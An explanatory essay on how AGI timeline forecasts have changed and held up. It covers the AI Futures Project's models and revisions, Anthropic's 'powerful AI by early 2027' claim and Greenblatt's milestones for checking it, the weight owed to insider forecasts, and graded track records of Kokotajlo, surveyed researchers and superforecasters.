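| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

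In early 2025, the same modelling work brought the two men's dates closer together. Kokotajlo found the argument about gaps convincing and moved his date later by a year. He suspected it persuaded him partly because companies were getting smaller gains from training larger models. Lifland moved his earlier by a year because the models' dates were earlier than his own.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both then moved their forecasts later. Lifland cited the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029, around the time he talked with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view of timelines he broadly shared. By November, Kokotajlo was saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

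In December 2025, the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. It still starts from METR's time horizons, but it projects them by effective compute instead of by date, so the trend can slow if companies can't keep increasing their spending, or speed up if AI takes over research. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, and how fast AI will improve once it can do all AI research itself.

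The new model moved the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence about AI. In the new model, AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the later date, although he still felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away.

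Newspapers then reported that he had postponed the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project found several errors in this coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's output, which was a different kind of estimate.
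- The same four treated the dates shown on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's assumptions.

Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, to December 2030. Comparing this new median with the old mode of 2027 makes the delay look like more than three years. The newspapers were right that he had moved his date later, but they exaggerated how much. The project accepted some responsibility because it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

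### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time, the main reason was new evidence. METR had released an improved version of its test, and new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year.

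A simple calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, Kokotajlo's old figures give 12 doublings of 5.5 months each, ending in autumn 2031. His new figures, used in the earlier example, give 10.4 doublings of four months each, ending in autumn 2029. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 18 months of that two-year difference and the lower requirement for about six. Both dates are later than his actual medians because this calculation leaves out any acceleration.

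Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date matches the example in which each doubling takes 10% less time. His model doesn't use that exact curve, so the match is partly a coincidence. But the match shows that his forecast still depended on acceleration, the part of the original models that titotal found least justified.

The AI Futures Project also mentioned the growing use of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group gave a little weight to AI company researchers who continued to predict that AI would soon automate their work.

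By August, the AI Futures Project wanted to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers at those companies. It gave uplift the most weight.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making these programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 100%. He expected an Automated Coder to make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. The gain would have to double about 4.2 times to reach that level. He estimated that each doubling would take five months, which would put the 20-fold speedup in spring 2028.

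This method is easier to interpret than time horizons, but its inputs are uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported on average that AI made them four times as fast. If that were right, and the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be mid-2027. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's other figures gives a date of spring 2029.

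The growth rate is harder to trust than the starting level. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.25 was a median among 30 of its heaviest Claude Code users, while the later figure of four was an average from another survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different people and different kinds of average. Kokotajlo used a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly because researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

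All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and each method relies on the same forecast of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift figures, and they acknowledged that unconscious bias was possible.

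The August medians were slightly earlier than April's, partly because the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo set his date one month before the model's. The new assumption that no government slows development could also explain some of the difference from previous medians.

### Did other forecasters move with them?

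The milestones differ, so the dates in this table are more useful for following one person over time than for comparing people. The directions of change come from FutureSearch, except Erdil's, which follows from his two dates.

| Forecaster | Median, with the date of the forecast | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 2036 for 99% of remote jobs (November 2023) | |
| Ege Erdil | 2063 for 99% of remote jobs (November 2023); about 2045 for all remote work (April 2025) | Earlier between 2023 and 2025 |
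| Tamay Besiroglu | | Later between 2023 and 2025 |
| Metaculus | About 2033 for general AI (March 2023) | Later during 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | | Later during 2025 |
| Peter Wildeford | | Later during 2025 |
| Benjamin Todd | | Earlier during 2025 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | |
| FutureSearch | 2033 for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Earlier between January and April 2026 |

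Most of the forecasters FutureSearch followed moved in the same direction at roughly the same time. Their dates became earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then became later during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. FutureSearch associates the first period with ChatGPT, the second with xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and the third with Anthropic.

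Forecasters did not all move in the same direction. Todd's date moved earlier during 2025 while others' moved later. Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize together, moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025. FutureSearch also selected people who had published at least two precise forecasts, and its claim about early 2026 covers only those who changed their minds, so someone who saw the same coding agents and kept their date wouldn't count against it.

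Forecasters who moved in the same direction still disagree about the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and revise their forecasts at the same time, but their AGI medians were about three years apart in April 2025 and four years apart in April 2026. A reader of the August update pointed out that the two still weren't converging, although Kokotajlo's date was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

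## How much weight do forecasts from inside AI companies deserve?

Some of the earliest predicted dates for AGI come from people who run AI companies. They can study systems months before the public does, but they also raise money from investors who hope AGI is close.

### What insiders have said

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In October 2023, he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. His 2011 forecast implied that this chance should fall to 44% (40 divided by 90) once 2018 passed without human-level AI, so by keeping it at 50% he had become slightly more optimistic about AGI arriving by 2028.

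Demis Hassabis, who founded the company with Legg and runs it, gives later dates. Lockwood, whose website collects such predictions, quotes him as expecting AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. The head of the Chinese company Baidu said AGI was more than ten years away.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2023 that within two or three years AI might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was about a much more capable system, which he called "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* described this as an admission that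 he had no clear timeline. In February 2025, Amodei considered powerful AI possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030.

Anthropic then turned this into an official forecast, but worded it in two different ways. In its submission to the White House on March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarized the submission as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, where he had made only the weaker claim. "Could" is compatible with a 25% chance, while "we expect" suggests more than 50%. In the submission, Anthropic also stated more firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

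In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or "considerably further out". His earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027 in 15 months. An earliest possible date has to move as time passes, whatever the forecaster believes, so this change is weak support for sceptics who compare it to Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars. Their comparison works better against the forecast worded "we expect", which will be wrong if mid-2027 passes without powerful AI.

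In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal narrower than AGI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about such dates. Companies often set goals that they have less than an even chance of meeting, so the date shouldn't be read as a median forecast.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known argument for AGI by 2027, the 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the series.

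Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high school student (GPT-4) in four years, and that four more years of the same trends should bring a similar jump. His abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives yearly rates in orders of magnitude.

| Source of progress | Per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
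| More computation | 0.5 | 2 |
| More efficient algorithms | 0.5 | 2 |
| Effective compute | 1 | 4, or 10,000 times |
| "Unhobbling" | | An additional gain |

Unhobbling means removing limits on how people can use a model, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can operate a computer. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in the series, Aschenbrenner allowed for three to six orders of magnitude by 2027. He named a shortage of training data as a major uncertainty.

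Aschenbrenner's first two rates have held up very well. The Epoch AI data that Scott Alexander used to check Cotra's report gives 0.56 orders of magnitude a year for computation and 0.48 for algorithms, almost exactly his figures.

Unhobbling is much harder to quantify. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a guide to the essays, explains that Aschenbrenner estimated how much such improvements help in terms of effective compute. Suppose a new tool raises a model's score on a coding test from 20% to 40%, and training with ten times as much computation would have done the same. The tool then counts as one order of magnitude of effective compute. But if it doesn't improve the model's legal advice, it counts as zero on a legal test, so the estimate depends on which test the forecaster picks. Forecasters could also count some improvements twice, as better algorithms and as unhobbling.

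The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is converting orders of magnitude of effective compute into school ages. He assumed that an equal increase in effective compute would bring an equal jump in general ability, which treats ability as a single quantity. Under the formula Gwern used for GPT-3, 10,000 times as much computation lowers a model's prediction error by about 36%, but nobody knows which jobs a model with 36% less error can do.

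By October 2026, about three and a half of his four years had passed, and AI's abilities were very uneven. Wiblin describes an AI system that manages a café in Stockholm for the company Andon Labs. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. A high school student could probably have avoided ordering the eggs, but couldn't have disproved a famous geometry conjecture, as an OpenAI model did that year.

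### Making Anthropic's forecast checkable

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out what would have to happen for Anthropic to be right. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least about as fast as it would go with human researchers.
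- Do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company in most relevant fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%. His own estimate was 6%, which included some allowance for the possibility that Anthropic knew better.

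Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the period in between, so Greenblatt constructed some from *AI 2027*. He judged that AI in October 2025 was roughly as advanced as the scenario had predicted for June 2025. In the scenario, something like powerful AI arrived 27 months after that point, but Anthropic's forecast left only about 17 months, so he shortened the scenario's intervals to about 60% of their length.

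| Date | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
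| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row.

His main reason was that the path requires progress far faster than any measured trend. He started with AI that could do 1.5-hour tasks inside a company with a 50% success rate. Reaching two-week tasks by June would require task length to double about every six weeks. Going from there to tasks of "many months" by September would require a doubling about every three and a half weeks, if "many months" means six. METR's data showed task length doubling every three and a half to seven months.

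He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to close the gap. He thought AI progress would be only about 70% faster even if engineers worked ten times as fast. AI had often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at a task to beating all of them. He thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after AI automated engineering.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for one counterargument. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do any software engineering on its own, and by then it was fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the rest. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

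Readers of the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* questioned whether Anthropic still believed its forecast. One called it a slightly stale "company line" that nobody had officially withdrawn. Another pointed out that Anthropic was projecting revenue of only $70 billion for 2028, which seems small for a company that expects to have AI equivalent to a country of geniuses. Others replied that companies prefer targets they can beat. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached two thirds of that figure by May 2026, so the projection does look too cautious, and it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believed.

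Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from a single failure, because a 50% forecast should fail half the time. He gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving on time, and Anthropic's forecast is assumed here to be 50%. On those numbers, a failure would favour his view by 94 to 50, or a little less than 2 to 1, while an on-time arrival would favour Anthropic's by about 8 to 1.

### What happened in 2026

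So far, progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the path called for. He had extended METR's trend to project a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. By July, according to Wiblin, the best systems were often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, about as long as METR's tests could measure. Greenblatt thinks AI's horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is two to three times shorter, which gives 4 to 12 hours, below the June milestone of two weeks, or 80 working hours.

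On this path, AI would complete huge, easily checked programming projects, such as rewriting a compiler, in October or November 2026. That part happened early, as Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself near the start of the year. By March, Greenblatt thought AI could do half of such tasks even when they would take people somewhere between a month and several years, provided they needed few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but Redwood Research now estimates that it is around 20 times as long.

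Most evidence about how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had not come true by November. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic later gave a figure of 80% of merged code, which may be lower because it measured something different. The share of code AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. In 2025, when Claude was already writing a large part of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

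If AI made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, as the company's survey figure from April 2026 suggests, Anthropic would be ahead of even the June milestone. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that the real multiplier was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. He had forecast 1.75 for the end of the year, so by his estimate that level arrived eight months early. It almost matched the March milestone of 1.8, but the milestones rose to about 5 by September.

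He turned a company-wide speed-up into faster AI progress using a rough formula, in which the supply of chips stays fixed and better algorithms account for two thirds of progress:

rate of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed-up)^0.55 + 1/3

Under Greenblatt's formula, a productivity speed-up of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a speed-up of 1.55 makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of only about 5.3 under this formula, but Anthropic estimated that it would take one roughly ten times larger than the speed-up it observed. If Anthropic is right, the productivity gain it reported speeds up progress much less than the figure suggests.

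Anthropic also tested whether its Mythos model could choose research directions. In cases its researchers picked because they thought they had chosen badly, AI models rated Mythos's suggestion better than the researchers' choice 64% of the time. That fell to 20% in cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well. Wiblin considers Anthropic's evidence consistent with AI greatly speeding up its own development in 2027 or 2028, but not conclusive.

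### Access and interest

Access to unreleased systems is most useful for predicting the next few months. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos made about six months' worth of progress in three months, and employees knew this before anyone else. But over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its earlier rate, so an employee who expected the acceleration to last would probably have been wrong. Private access helps even less with two-year forecasts like the one Anthropic made in March 2025.

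Outsiders also can't check much of what insiders know. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that human research, not help from AI, had produced the gains Anthropic could identify. The company said its interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", though it gave external reviewers more detail.

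Company leaders gain money, recruits and political attention when people believe AGI is near. But Legg and Hassabis had much the same financial interest and still gave different dates, so these incentives can't fully explain the forecasts. Leading companies have also asked for ways to slow development down, which would be an unusual way to promote their products. Paul Christiano, by then a US government employee with no AI company to promote, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, a range that overlaps with Amodei's.

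Official forecasts can also differ from what employees think. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon, though many employees expected it only somewhat later. He believed well-informed employees would put the company's speed-up closer to 1.5 than to 4. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join these companies, so agreement among employees is weaker evidence than it looks.

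Some AI company researchers whom the AI Futures Project respects expect automated AI research even sooner than the group does, and they have repeated this in private. The group does not "put too much weight on such claims", because many other researchers expect later dates, but thinks "it does count for something". It reasons that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

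An example with invented numbers shows why these forecasts deserve little weight. Suppose an Automated Coder has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. If it will arrive by then, there is a 95% chance that some company researchers are already predicting it. If it won't, there is still an 80% chance, because some people are always optimistic. Hearing the prediction raises the probability of arrival by 2029 from 50% to only 54%, while hearing no such predictions would lower it to 20%.

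A careful measurement of the speed-up inside the companies would deserve much more weight than any date forecast by a company leader. Greenblatt would like an outside organisation to survey employees who understand exactly what the question means, because Anthropic has published almost nothing about how it surveyed its own. He wrote in April 2026 that if he came to believe the speed-up was fourfold, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

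## Which forecasts have held up, and did outsiders do better?

Nobody can yet say whose AGI forecast was best, because nearly all the predicted dates are still in the future. But people also predicted test scores, training costs, revenue and products, and many of those predictions have now come true or failed. They make it possible to compare people in the AI safety community with two groups of outsiders, AI researchers and professional forecasters.

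### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for each following year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should point to an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

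In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with him year by year. The table gives some of the main hits and misses.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies offer chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers it within about a year | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
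| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes widespread | It had much less visible effect than he feared |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Mostly right |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | A system called Cicero did this in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
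| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work, without speeding up economic growth | Right so far |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate ideological territories | This didn't happen |

Kokotajlo got the order of the technical steps right by asking what people could obviously do next with the technology they had. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such models can check each other's work. He told Collier that he was partly lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected companies to build agents by training language models on games. They used coding, mathematics and web research problems instead. He hadn't worked out that processing a game's images would be very expensive and bring in little revenue.

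Kokotajlo's predictions about politics and society were worse. The story refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The reader considered all 7 wrong predictions at least speculative. In an earlier review that used the same scale, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged less than two thirds of Kokotajlo's score, but Asimov had been looking 36 years ahead on average.

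The reader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Another grader could easily have reached a different total. The reader listed the prediction that none of the most impressive models of 2024 would be substantially bigger than earlier ones. When Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models that year, Kokotajlo agreed.

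Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 story, then listed exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than in the story. The joke overstates his accuracy, but few people in 2021 publicly predicted anything this close to what happened. But people talk about this story because it did well, and nobody has graded a large set of other 2021 forecasts in the same way.

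Collier asked how much this record should make her believe *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier story but includes more technological changes, such as AI that keeps learning after its release and AI that takes over AI research. His success in predicting chatbots and agents is weaker evidence about those changes, because nobody has yet seen anything like them.

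### How AI 2027 is doing

The AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each quantitative measure was moving relative to the scenario. It concluded that these measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
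|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The starting score on SWE-bench Verified was 72%, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. By contrast, its time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's original model, though only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph the team shared in 2025.

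The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The team preferred the second method because it didn't want computing power to dominate. That choice made the team's own forecast look worse, which counts in its favour.

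By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had raised the team's estimate to between 70% and 90%. But the team had stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench, and its computing-power predictions for late 2025, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. The team also reported some clear misses. China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort, the leading American companies weren't as secure as in the story, and the survey the team used to measure public attention to AI showed no increase.

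The team wrote the predictions, decided which ones to count, and estimated some of the results itself. An outsider can check a test score or a company's revenue, but there is no public measurement of AI's effect on the speed of AI research that everyone accepts. The team's lowest score, 17%, was for its prediction about that effect. In a reply at Second Thoughts, a blog that had examined the grading, a team member said the score was low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, the starting point.

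At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Such calculations stretch the whole scenario by a single factor. But the scenario's events for 2025 mostly continued existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development. Someone who expected the trends to continue without that acceleration would have been about as accurate so far.

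### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are the main record of what informed people outside the safety community believed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, from the time of *Superintelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The same respondents gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

AI Impacts' first survey gave a median of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence. Its definition was much stricter, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists two more surveys, from 2018 and 2019, with medians of 2068 and 2060. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, gave a median of 2047.

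The surveyed researchers' dates have therefore moved towards those that many AI safety researchers already held. This doesn't show that the safety researchers were right, since both groups could be wrong. The survey answers are also hard to score. The 2023 dates for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart, so someone grading the answers in 2050 could find them right or badly wrong depending on the question.

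### Forecasters with money and reputations at stake

Professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on two tests, even though they should have some advantages over survey respondents, because they spend longer on each question and have reasons to be accurate. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, paid for forecasts of several AI test scores. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH competition problems by June 2022, but Google's Minerva solved about half. They expected a top score of about 57% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and the best result was about 67%.

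The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters worked in teams on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and rewarded both accuracy and good written arguments. Forecasts closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The superforecasters expected the cost of the most expensive AI training run to rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. Developers passed the 2030 figure in 2023. Participants with low forecasts had argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that companies were cutting costs, and that better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models. These arguments would have been reasonable if the industry hadn't been about to discover a very profitable product.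 Hadshar noted in 2023 that the forecast for 2024 was already wrong, although actual costs were still far below Cotra's forecast for 2025.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
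|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's in his bet with Yudkowsky. All four results happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the evidence favouring the experts over the superforecasters is closer to what a single question provides, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, it would be about 65 to 1.

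The experts may just have been more optimistic about technology in their own fields. In climate technology, that made them less accurate than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

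Individual participants in both groups also did no better than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This fits Christiano's view that trends are unusually good guides. However, many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where simple methods like these tend to do well.

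### Outsiders' dates for AGI

The tournament also asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046, though only nine AI experts answered. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave 2040 for a "general AI" that had to meet stricter criteria, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date for the easier milestone.

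The forecasters' answers varied widely with how the question was asked. During the tournament, their median probability that Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist was about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, defined this time as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. In the same survey, about 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years.

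Some of the answers are inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. This small inconsistency matters little by itself, but it suggests that many respondents were choosing a number that felt suitably small.

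The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, panelists expected AI to have a larger impact in 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

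People often drop the "if". Taken at face value, the experts' figures put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only some years later. The panel's definition also requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could do nearly all AI research but was a mediocre negotiator wouldn't qualify, so a panelist could accept Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder and still answer 2050.

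Superforecasters now give an earlier date for AGI than AI experts do, whereas in 2022 their date was 14 years later than the experts'. The comparison is imperfect because the people and definitions are different, but superforecasters no longer stand out as the group that expects AGI latest.

### Can someone who refuses to give a date be scored?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long declined to publish a timeline. He compares swapping AGI dates to swapping astrological signs, and he thought the title *AI 2027* would damage its authors' credibility when that year came. But in a 2025 LessWrong argument about Open Philanthropy's old forecasts, several people pointed out that he had made predictions of a kind.

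The clearest is Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. If we ignore the value of having Caplan's money for 13 years, the bet implies at least a 50% chance of extinction by then. For someone who discounts future money at 3% a year, the bet is fair if the chance is about 27%. The stake is also so small that it is hard to know how seriously to take the bet, and one participant in the argument called it a joking prediction.

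Yudkowsky made his other prediction in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly" long from there. He added that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten, which such a child would start in September 2028. If "a fair chance" means 50%, his median for extinction was late 2028, but the phrase could just as well mean 30% or 70%. He had also meant to calm people down, so the remark is a strange basis for saying that he predicted a particular early date.

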